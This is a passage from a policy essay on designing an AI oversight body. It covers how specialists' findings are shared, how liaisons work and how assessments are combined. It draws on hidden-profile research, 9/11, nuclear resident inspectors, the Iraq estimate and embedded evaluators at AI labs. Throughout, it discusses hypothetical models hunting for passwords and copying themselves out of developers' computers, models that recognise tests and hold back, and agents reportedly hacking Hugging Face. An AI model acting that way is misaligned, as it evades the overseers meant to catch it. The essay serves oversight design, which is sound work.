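Other economists disputed the diagnosis in Besley and Hennessy's letter. Hodgson (*Letter to the Queen*) thought the letter inadequate and organised a reply. The Progressive Economics Forum's *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009) blamed an arrogant and closed-minded profession. If so, pooling information would have helped less, because experts in different institutions shared the same mistaken belief. Besley and Hennessy's letter partly supports this view, since it reports that most people were convinced the banks knew what they were doing.

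An AI oversight body could also fail this way. If every department assumed that models behave the same in tests as in real use, comparing their reports would not reveal the mistake. Finding it would take somebody willing to question the assumption, and that person might have to come from outside the body.

### Why not use generalists?

A group with a hidden profile risks wasting its specialists' knowledge, but that is not a reason to replace them with generalists. A body of generalists would have fewer boundaries, but also much less knowledge to combine. In the password example, the body needs a hacking specialist to design a test that catches a model copying itself, and a behaviour specialist to recognise that a search for passwords is a habit and not an accident. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch note that highly complex work typically requires experts with different training.

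Giving every student all the information worked because there were only 48 facts. Suppose an oversight body has six departments that each produce 50 findings a month. Those 300 findings form 44,850 possible pairs and about 4.5 million possible groups of three. The password warning would be one of those groups. Nobody could check them all, so departments have to use thresholds and summaries to discard most of what they see, even though some useful information will be lost.

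This problem is easy to miss in hindsight. Once something has gone wrong, people know which facts mattered and can connect them, as they did with the clues to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Vaughan warns against judging NASA in this way. Every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so damaged O-rings did not stand out at the time as they do now. The password example is also too easy, because it contains no irrelevant facts. Participants in a hidden-profile experiment have a similar advantage, since the researchers have made sure there is a best answer.

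Disasters are also a biased sample, because few people study the occasions when a review worked. NASA had held the same reviews before 24 earlier launches, none of which failed fatally. Challenger is therefore good evidence of how an expert body can fail, but not of how often that happens.

### What has helped groups share what they know?

Some obvious remedies have done little. In the experiments that Nicholson and colleagues reviewed, changing the group's size or making it more accountable to an outside audience did not improve information sharing or decisions. Training people to be vigilant about information brought more facts into the discussion, but their review does not list it among the remedies that also improved decisions.

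Three remedies improved both:

- having a member who genuinely disagreed with the majority;
- making the group rank all the options instead of just choosing one;
- telling the group which member knew about which subject.

Telling people who knows what is probably the easiest of these for an oversight body. If the behaviour specialist knows exactly who tests whether models can copy themselves, he can take his odd finding about passwords to that person. The information has to be specific, because the 1985 students did badly when they had heard only that others might have different facts. A directory of experts also won't help him recognise that the finding is worth passing on.

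The order of discussion matters as well. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40% of groups solved the problem when members exchanged facts before stating their preferences, compared with 7% when they started with preferences. The head of a synthesising office could apply this result simply by asking each department what it found before asking whether it thinks the model is safe.

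The evidence on organised disagreement is mixed. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups made better decisions but had more personal conflict when one member acted as devil's advocate, assigned to argue against the favoured option. In another study, assigning each member a candidate to defend led groups to share more private facts but did not improve their choice. People may discount an objection when they know someone was told to make it.

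Recent experiments with AI agents help to distinguish summarising what departments volunteer from making them disclose more, two jobs that a synthesising office might do. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, first gave hidden-profile tasks to people, including one about where to flee in a disaster. Individuals with all the facts were right 60% of the time. People with divided facts were right 13% of the time before discussion and 39% afterwards. Discussion helped more than it had in 1985, but people with divided facts still did much worse than individuals with all of them.

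The researchers then tried different ways of running the discussion among AI agents on 18 tasks. The models are now well behind the frontier.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 4% correct | 17% correct |
| A "secretary" agent summarises what the others have disclosed | 24% | 71% |
| Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option may be wrong | 80% | 73% |
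| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 93% | 98% |

A summary helped, but for GPT-4.1 it helped far less than making the agents bring out new facts. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, went further with a controller that chose who should speak next and what to ask for. It often called on the agent who had spoken least or disagreed most, and its discussions were more accurate than fixed or unstructured ones. AI agents are an imperfect guide to how officials behave, and disclosing everything is practical only when there are few facts. Still, these results are a reason to doubt a synthesising office that waits for reports and summarises them.

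Nicholson and colleagues tested a way to make people look for what a report leaves out. They asked groups choosing a job candidate to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. This helped the groups share information and make better decisions. The chair of the password meeting could ask the specialists to imagine that the model has escaped from the developer's computers and to work out how. They would need to explain where it found a password, who was watching and whether it could copy itself, and each specialist knows one of those things.

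## What do liaisons do, and when do they fail?

In the password example, the developer liaison knew the fact that made the other two dangerous, but had no reason to think it did. What liaisons notice and pass on depends partly on where they work. Some work on loan at another agency. Some stay in their own department as its named contact. Others work inside a developer on behalf of the government or an independent testing group.

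| Post | What the liaison may see | What the liaison may pass on | What the liaison may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff on loan to another agency | Whatever the host's systems and their own clearance allow | Usually only what the host agrees to release | Very little |
| Contact point in a department | The department's findings and other people's questions | Whatever the department's head has cleared | Who should answer a question, and how soon |
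| Expert placed at a developer | The models, records and staff that a law or agreement covers | Findings, usually without trade secrets | What to examine next, but seldom whether the company may proceed |

People on loan to another organisation tend to learn the most about it but have the least freedom to report what they learn, because the information belongs to the host. A contact point can speak freely for her department but knows only what her colleagues think to tell her. Still, contact points need few resources, and everyone can see from a list of them who knows what, which helped groups in the hidden-profile experiments.

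### Twenty-eight links or eight

Eight departments form 28 pairs (8 × 7 ÷ 2). If every pair needs its own link, somebody has to maintain 28 links, and a ninth department would add eight more. A central hub needs only eight links, one to each department, and a ninth would add one.

The drawback of a hub is its workload. Suppose each pair of departments has three questions a week to settle, and each question takes half an hour of a liaison's time. With direct links, each department deals with 21 questions, which takes ten and a half hours. If one person at the hub handles all 84 questions, she needs 42 hours, more than a normal working week. Urgent questions wait in the same queue as the rest, and when she is ill, all eight departments lose touch with one another.

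A hub also adds a handover. If people preserve an important qualification, such as "if it has a password", in 80% of handovers, it survives only 64% of the time when a message goes through the hub instead of directly to the recipient.

A mixture of a hub and direct links is probably better than either alone. Most departments rarely need each other, so a hub can handle their questions. The team that studies model behaviour needs to talk to every other department, and linking it directly to all seven brings the total to 15 links.

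### Two hijackers and a report that nobody sent

American agencies had liaisons in place but still failed to share what they knew about two of the hijackers of 11 September 2001. That failure is a hard case for anyone who trusts in liaisons.

In late 1999 the NSA picked up signs that several men linked to al-Qaeda would meet in Malaysia in January. One of them was Khalid al-Mihdhar. Officials copied his passport as he passed through Dubai, and the CIA learned that it contained a US visa. The CIA collected intelligence abroad, while the FBI looked for terrorists at home, so the FBI most needed to know about the visa.

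Four FBI agents were working in the CIA's bin Laden unit on 5 January 2000. According to CBS News, they and their CIA colleagues opened the incoming cables, which mentioned the visa, and one agent drafted a report of the information for the FBI that day. He needed permission from the unit's deputy chief to send it. On the deputy chief's instructions, a CIA desk officer added a note to the draft telling him to hold off for now. About a week later the agent asked whether the report was dead or needed rewriting. Investigators found no reply, and nobody sent the report.

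Within hours of writing that note, the same desk officer told CIA stations abroad that the passport details had gone to the FBI. Investigators found no evidence that they had. Anyone who read her cable had good reason to think the FBI already had the details.

Posting a CIA officer to FBI headquarters did not help either. The officer briefed supervisors there about the Malaysia meeting but apparently left out the visa.

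On 15 January Mihdhar flew to Los Angeles with Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had also been in Malaysia. The CIA learned in March that Hazmi had made the trip, and again did not tell the FBI or put either man on the watchlist used at the border. The two moved to San Diego, lived under their own names and for a time rented rooms from an FBI informant, who reported nothing that worried his handler. Secrecy within the CIA hardly explains the failure, since the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) counted 50 to 60 people who had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel.

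Mihdhar left the country in June 2000 and returned in July 2001. On 11 June, shortly before his return, a CIA analyst met in New York with FBI agents investigating al-Qaeda's attack on the warship USS Cole. The agents saw photographs from the Malaysia meeting. The analyst knew about Mihdhar's visa, but the agents did not know to ask about it, and he did not believe he had the authority to tell them.

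The FBI finally found out from another of its staff on loan to the CIA. A CIA colleague had asked her to reread the old cables about Malaysia when she had time. On 21 August 2001 she found the ones about the visa and Hazmi's flight, and within days both men were on the watchlist. FBI headquarters asked the New York office to look for Mihdhar but marked the request as routine, and the office gave it to an agent who had never handled such a case. He had not found either man by 11 September, when they helped hijack American Airlines Flight 77 and crash it into the Pentagon.

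### Why having people in the room was not enough

In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, the Justice Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, identified five points at which the FBI learned, or could have learned, more about the two men. The inspector general blamed individuals, but also the FBI's poor arrangements for sharing information with the intelligence agencies.

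The FBI agents on loan to the CIA unit had no clearly defined duty to pass anything on. They helped with the unit's work, and their own managers gave them little instruction. When four people could read a cable and none of them had to act on it, each could reasonably leave it to the others. CIA officers could assume that the agents would tell the FBI, and the agents could assume that the unit would send whatever it wanted to release.

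The agent who did act needed the CIA's permission to share its information. The CIA had a legitimate interest in checking what left the building, since a careless report can expose a source. But the deputy chief could hold the draft without refusing it or giving a reason. The reason for the delay is still unclear, because everyone involved told investigators that they remembered nothing about the unsent report. If the rules had sent any unanswered request to a more senior official after 24 hours, somebody at the CIA would have had to decide, on the record, whether the FBI should know about the visa.

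Nobody checked that the FBI had received the information, either. The desk officer wrote in a cable that it had been passed on, although no one at the FBI had acknowledged it. That mistake may have done more harm than writing nothing, because it gave later readers a reason not to send the information again.

It is uncertain how much a prompt report would have changed. The inspector general found no evidence that any agency had specific intelligence about the plot. The FBI might have looked into the two men and found nothing, but it would have had twenty months to look for them instead of three weeks. The analyst who found the cables in August was also on loan, in the same divided position as the agents in January 2000, and the main difference was that someone had asked her a specific question.

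### Inspectors who live near the reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed staff at power plants since the late 1970s, and expanded the practice after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. These resident inspectors, normally at least two at each site, have offices in the plant. They visit the control room, attend the morning planning meeting, watch tests and repairs, and read the reports in which workers record faults. When something goes wrong, they can be in the control room within minutes. They cannot order a shutdown, but they report to an NRC regional office, and the commission can order one.

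Federal regulation gives a resident inspector immediate access to the plant "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and radiation checks. The plant must give the inspector an office free of charge. Its staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to, so inspectors have some chance of seeing the plant as it normally runs.

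The obvious danger is capture, in which liaisons come to share the outlook of the organisation they watch or depend on its goodwill. The NRC limits an inspector to seven years at one site, up from five previously, and restricts ownership of shares in the companies it regulates. Managers visit to check the inspectors' objectivity as well as the plant. A longer stay gives inspectors more time to learn the machinery, but it also makes them more likely to form friendships at the site.

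In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed bank supervision for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found its staff too deferential to the banks they supervised. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. If that is typical, a seven-year limit comes far too late, and managers need a way to notice deference early, such as having a second team examine the same records.

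Inspectors can also stay independent and still miss a problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully communicated what they knew.

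The inspectors had the access that the FBI's agents were not free to use, but the warning still did not get through. The hacking specialist who filed "two runs in ten" as minor made the same kind of mistake. It is hard to say how often resident inspectors prevent accidents, because every American power reactor has them and there are no similar plants without them to compare.

### Amodei's proposal for AI companies

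On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a version of this for AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked every frontier developer to give independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access so that they could verify that the company kept to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Amodei also wanted developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and saw outside verification as the way to make promises to do so believable.

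He committed Anthropic to the idea whether or not others followed. That went well beyond the company's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Anthropic asked developers to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

The investigation of that summer's hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown the limits of a short visit. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from another nonprofit at first got two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back, for six days in total. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reported that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents because there was too much material to read. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

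Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI, and the White House accord soon called for outside auditors too. Agreeing on terms was harder. Both companies had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, fearing leaks of trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

### Six people at Anthropic

In mid-October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started work. NDTV reported that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing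 what was removed.

Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers working with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This restriction protects secrets, but it also keeps METR's specialists outside the team from helping unless Anthropic gives them access.

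Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, work on a narrow question and need approval to publish.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that six people could audit a frontier developer. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, so the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with them. The hub faces the same bottleneck. Six people can still find a great deal by reading well-chosen records, but they need to be able to choose the records themselves.

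A separate METR study, which began before the embedding scheme, shows some of what deep access can produce. Researchers analysed Anthropic's internal data for about eleven weeks and interviewed its employees. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported their estimate that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. An oversight body worried about being surprised would want to know that, and outsiders could not have estimated it as confidently from released products.

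Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made the work harder to check, but said that explaining what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. That is a reasonable concern about competitors, but a much weaker reason to withhold the redacted material from a government analyst with a security clearance, who could check the estimate without publishing it.

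### Narrower access at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the company's promise to provide access to things such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each evaluation required.

OpenAI set much tighter conditions than Anthropic. Apollo's team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts the team, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read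 the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no common standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a central purpose of Amodei's proposal. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Transluce has six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

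| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | Company's commitment | Company's agreement |
| Who chooses the watchers | The regulator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Apollo |
| Talking to employees | Same access as plant staff | Company encourages it | Approved employees, others through OpenAI |
| Length of stay | Up to seven years | Continuing | Four months |
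| Publication | The regulator decides | No company veto, some redactions | Two reports, some redactions, limits on using conversations |
| Power behind the findings | The regulator can order a shutdown | Publicity | Publicity |

An employee's willingness to talk matters as much as the written terms. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an engineer who has followed the dispute may now hesitate to tell an evaluator about something that looks odd.

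Evaluators face pressure from the developers they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News, but developers give it access and free use of their models. It needs their cooperation for its next study, and its staff could probably find well-paid jobs with them. A developer can also choose its evaluator, which gives it leverage that no power company has over the NRC.

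In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). The two men no longer disagree about the need for a law, at least on embedding. A law could let a public authority choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, which would remove much of the developers' leverage over them.

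### Giving a liaison a job that works

Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a new model will run for days on computers that hold many passwords. Apollo's staff could discuss it only if the engineer was on the approved list or OpenAI joined the conversation. They could publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it or they established it another way. METR's team at Anthropic could follow it up the same afternoon. But a published report might come out weeks after the model started running, and neither team is a government's liaison. An oversight body's liaison would need a named official to receive urgent findings before publication.

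It would also need written duties that cover what went wrong in the bin Laden unit:

- The liaison must report certain things within a day, including any plan to give a model more access or less supervision.
- If the developer objects, the liaison tells the oversight body that something is being held back, and senior people on both sides settle the matter within two days.
- A message counts as delivered only when the recipient has replied and said what will happen next.
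- Any employee may speak to the liaison in private.

The oversight body should employ the liaison, decide on promotions and bar the liaison from joining the developer they were posted to for some time afterwards. Because the field changes so fast, a term of two or three years seems more sensible than seven, provided each liaison overlaps with the next.

None of this would have helped Davis-Besse's inspectors recognise what the corrosion meant. Liaisons also need regular contact with specialists who know which facts would change their conclusions. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a small example from that year. CAISI's testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought them useless to an attacker. The team, which included experts in both computer security and AI agents, then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and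 the resulting attack worked about half the time.

A developer liaison could get some of that benefit by spending one day a week back at the oversight body. If the behaviour specialist told her there that the model looks for passwords, she would know to ask the engineers about it the next morning.

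## How would a synthesising office turn separate findings into one assessment?

After liaisons bring in the findings, someone has to decide what they mean together. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, has long had a procedure for this. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential commission's 2005 report on American intelligence failures, describes the usual steps. A senior officer settles the exact question and oversees a draft. The agencies comment on it and send representatives to argue over the wording, and any agency that still disagrees can add a dissent. Outside readers, the council's managers and a board chaired by the CIA's director then review the text. The process normally takes several months.

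An office watching AI could copy most of these steps but would have to work much faster. In the invented water company case, the release was only five weeks away. The office would also need to trace each finding to its origin and tell readers when a source turned out to be wrong, both of which American agencies did badly in 2002.

### One question and one form

The office would ask its departments a question that names the model, the ability, the conditions and a date. For example, could this model, by 1 March, copy itself out of its developer's computers and keep running without human help? Each department can then explain how its findings bear on that question, or reply that they don't. If the office asked only whether a new model is dangerous, the hacking department might assess whether it can break into networks and the behaviour department whether it deceives people, and nobody could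 combine the answers.

Departments should send their findings before their opinions, an order that helped groups in the hidden-profile experiments. A common form would record what happened, in how many attempts, under what conditions, and who saw it first. With a space for conditions, "two runs in ten, if it has a password" is less likely to be shortened to "passed". *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, similarly requires intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, keep information separate from assumptions, and explain what follows if an assumption is wrong.

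The form should also record how hard the department looked. In 2002 American analysts saw more activity in satellite images of Iraqi ammunition depots and took it as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. But the US government had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and the analysts did not know how much the coverage had grown. The WMD Commission concluded that much of the apparent increase in activity may have come from the extra images. An AI office could make the same mistake if its hacking department ran 400 tests in a month instead of 100 and reported four times as many alarming results.

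### Five findings or one?

Suppose the office thinks, before any findings arrive, that there is a 1% chance the model can copy itself to outside computers. One department then sends a finding that would appear in 60% of models with this ability and 20% of models without it. The finding is three times as likely if the model has the ability as if it doesn't.

Among 10,000 such models, 100 would have the ability, and the finding would turn up for 60 of them. It would also turn up for 1,980 of the 9,900 without the ability. So only 60 of the 2,040 models with the finding, or about 3%, would have the ability.

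The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and each independent finding of this strength multiplies the first number by three.

| Independent findings | Odds | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Five | 243 to 99 | 71% |

If five departments have one finding each, each could reasonably put the chance at 3% and do nothing. Only someone who sees all five findings can arrive at an estimate of 71%, and this is the best argument for having a synthesising office.

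However, the multiplication works only if the findings are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the model had the ability would learn nothing about one finding from seeing another. Suppose an analyst traces all five findings to one incident report from the developer. The hacking and behaviour departments had both read it, a foreign institute had passed on a summary, an intelligence agency had overheard two engineers discussing it, and a university researcher had used its data in a paper. The office has received five documents about one event, so the chance stays near 3%. The extra documents may show that the developer's report is genuine, but they don't make its contents any more alarming.

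Real cases often mix shared and independent sources. If three of the findings come from the developer's report and two from the departments' own separate tests, the first three count as one, leaving three independent pieces of evidence, and the chance is about 21%. Shared tools can also link findings that seem independent. A bug in the British testing software that several national institutes use could mislead all of them in the same way.

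The exact percentages are not very reliable, because somebody has to guess the starting chance and the strength of each finding. If each finding is only twice as likely when the ability exists, five independent ones bring the chance to 24% instead of 71%. With the original strengths but a starting chance of 0.1% instead of 1%, the result is 20%. The arithmetic is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. In this example, the analysts should first settle whether the findings share a source, since that alone can move the answer from 71% to 3%.

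### Likelihood, confidence and dissent

Officials need the result in words that everyone reads the same way. The ODNI standards divide probability into seven named bands. "Almost no chance" covers 1–5%, "unlikely" 20–45%, "likely" 55–80% and "almost certain" 95–99%. In the mixed case, the office would call the ability "unlikely", with a probability near the top of that band.

The standards also tell analysts not to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood describes the event, while confidence describes the evidence behind the judgement. An estimate of 21% might rest on months of testing or on three findings that nobody has checked. A minister might act on the estimate in the first case and ask for another week of tests in the second.

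The words for confidence are much vaguer than the words for likelihood. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because the 2007 version of the standards had not defined them. The current version lists factors that can affect confidence, such as the quantity and quality of the sources, but still does not define "high" or "low". An AI office could set its own rule, such as using "high confidence" only when at least two independent sources agree and its own staff have reproduced one of the results.

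The office should then print any dissent beside the judgement it disputes. The assessment might read:

> It is unlikely that the model could copy itself out by 1 March. We have low confidence in this judgement, because three of the five findings come from one developer report. The behaviour department disagrees and thinks it likely, because the model copied itself in a test that closely resembled the developer's network. Repeating that test on the real network would probably settle the matter.

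The way an assessment is delivered can undo this careful wording. The WMD Commission found that the short articles in the President's Daily Brief left little room to express doubt, and their headlines left none. A series of articles on one subject also looked like growing confirmation, even when they all came from the same source. The director of the proposed CAISI+ would have been able to put warnings in the same brief, and this route to the president would have needed safeguards. The ODNI standards already contain one, which requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from the previous one. That explanation should tell readers when nothing has changed.

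Finally, the office sends new questions back to the departments. The best question is usually the one whose answer would change the assessment most. With the chance at 21%, another independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 45%, while a clean result from the same kind of test would lower it to 12%. If the behaviour department warns that half of the models that would otherwise reveal the ability would recognise the test and hold back, a clean result would lower the chance only to 19%. The office might then spend its remaining time on a better-disguised test.

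### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. They concluded that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had chemical ones and was restarting its nuclear programme. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991.

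The judgement about biological weapons depended mainly on one man, codenamed Curveball, who described truck-mounted factories for making them. A foreign intelligence service interviewed him and would not let the Americans question him. The US defence intelligence staff who circulated his reports did not try to check whether he was reliable, because they thought that was the analysts' job.

Three other people seemed to confirm Curveball's story, with one report each. American officials had identified one of them as a fabricator in May 2002, but the defence agency that had circulated his report did not withdraw it, and analysts began using it again in July. Another took back his story in 2003. The Americans never learned who had supplied the third person's information. In 2004 the CIA formally judged that Curveball had made up his reports too. A fabricated report is about as likely to appear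 whether or not the weapons exist, so it should leave the odds roughly unchanged.

The wording had also become firmer. In December 2000 analysts wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. A year later they stated as fact that it had biological weapons.

Curveball's story then affected the chemical judgement. A senior analyst told the WMD Commission that his team had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. The biological reports pushed them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. The commission called this "layering", building one judgement on another without carrying forward the doubts about the first. The two judgements looked like separate reasons for alarm, although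 both depended partly on Curveball.

The nuclear judgement went wrong in a different way. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets, but believed other purchases and activities showed Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau was not persuaded by either argument.

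| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? | Was Iraq restarting its programme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Energy Department | No | Yes | Yes |
| State Department bureau | No | No | At most, in a limited way |

The estimate reported that "most agencies" believed Iraq was restarting its programme. This was accurate, but it concealed that the CIA and the Energy Department had incompatible reasons. If the Energy Department was right about the tubes and the CIA was right that the other evidence was not enough, the conclusion lacked sufficient support. Rockets were in fact the best explanation for the tubes.

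The army's rocket experts had also reassured the CIA by saying that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. Those experts later admitted that they had not known the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or of the Italian one it copied. A synthesising office therefore needs to ask what an expert has checked, as well as what the expert is qualified to judge.

The estimate contained warnings, including one that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. But that warning came on page 13 of 90, after two statements that Iraq was restarting the programme. The Los Angeles Times' *What other inquiries found* (2005) reports that a Senate committee concluded that the agencies had either overstated the underlying evidence or made judgements it did not support, and blamed groupthink. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed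 the analysts' conclusions. It also rejected the short deadline as the main cause of the errors, although the agencies had only about three weeks.

This was nearly the opposite of the failure over the hijackers in 2001. The bin Laden unit had a vital fact that other people needed, whereas most of the Iraq analysts already knew what their colleagues thought and agreed with them. More sharing would have exposed some of the bad sources, but CIA analysts already knew several reasons to doubt Curveball. A foreign service had told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the route his trucks supposedly took, and the analysts suggested that Iraq might have built it to deceive them.

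### What three real offices can demand

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee separates drafting from approval. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, a staff in the Cabinet Office, writes most of the assessments, and the committee's senior representatives from across government review and endorse them. The chair also heads the drafting staff and answers to the prime minister, according to the government's profile of the current chair, *Adrian Bird CB*.

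The committee seems to rely more on membership than on legal powers to get what it needs. Departments that want to influence an assessment have to take part. An older government page, *Joint Intelligence Committee*, stated that members had to alert their own ministers to assessments that seemed to require action, and that the chair was responsible for ensuring that the committee gave warnings. An AI office would benefit from both rules, since a named person would be at fault if a warning was not given or did not reach ministers.

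The committee was somewhat more careful than the Americans about the aluminium tubes, noting that it had no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear programme. But Britain's official Iraq inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that neither the committee nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had banned weapons. Every department was represented, but nobody argued that case. Since 2005 Britain has had a professional head of intelligence assessment, who maintains common standards for more than 1,700 analysts. The post is part of the organisation that drafts the assessments, so its holder has only limited independence from the people whose work they judge.

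The US Congress responded to the 2001 attacks and the Iraq estimate with a 2004 law that created a director of national intelligence. The National Intelligence Council became part of the director's office. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the law requires the office to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is objective and draws on all available sources. The office can set standards for the agencies, review their reports and send its findings to Congress.

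The council has been less able to make other agencies write for it. The CIA, which had been its main author, stopped co-authoring its assessments in 2025 during a dispute with Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, according to NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump*. Two people familiar with the matter said production had slowed, and five current and former officials said none of the assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The CIA replied that it participates fully through the council, and the director's office said output was close to its historic level. Even so, an agency with most of the experts can weaken a joint assessment by giving its own work priority.

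The office has also shrunk. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* reported in July 2026 that the office had just over half of the roughly 2,000 employees it had in January 2025. About 20 people had left or lost their posts at the council, including the senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe.

Some cuts had support from both parties. Officials from each conceded that the office duplicated the agencies' work, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Gabbard’s role diminished as Trump seeks to slash intelligence staff* (2025). Senator Tom Cotton, who proposed a limit of 650 staff, complained of an office "where coordinators coordinate with other coordinators". An AI office could have the same problem if its staff only circulate and edit the departments' reports. Analysts who trace sources and request new tests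 add something that the departments have not already done.

Jay Clayton took over as director in August, and a US official told Reuters (via NDTV) that Clayton recognises the council's value. The council would be a natural place to combine AI findings after the Super Intelligence Force's term ends, but it would first have to rebuild its staff and regain the CIA's support.

Finance is a closer comparison in one respect, because private companies hold most of the evidence. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to look for dangers that individual regulators might miss. The treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators sit on it. The Office of Financial Research supports it with data and analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) reports that the research office had 162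 staff and a budget of $119 million in 2024, compared with 36 staff and $11 million for the council.

The research office can issue subpoenas to collect data, a power that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. The council can also place large financial companies under stricter supervision. It has done this to four companies, but none has been under that supervision since 2018. For most other dangers, it can only make recommendations. It has used its formal power to recommend stricter rules to a regulator only once, for money market funds in 2012, and the regulator later acted.

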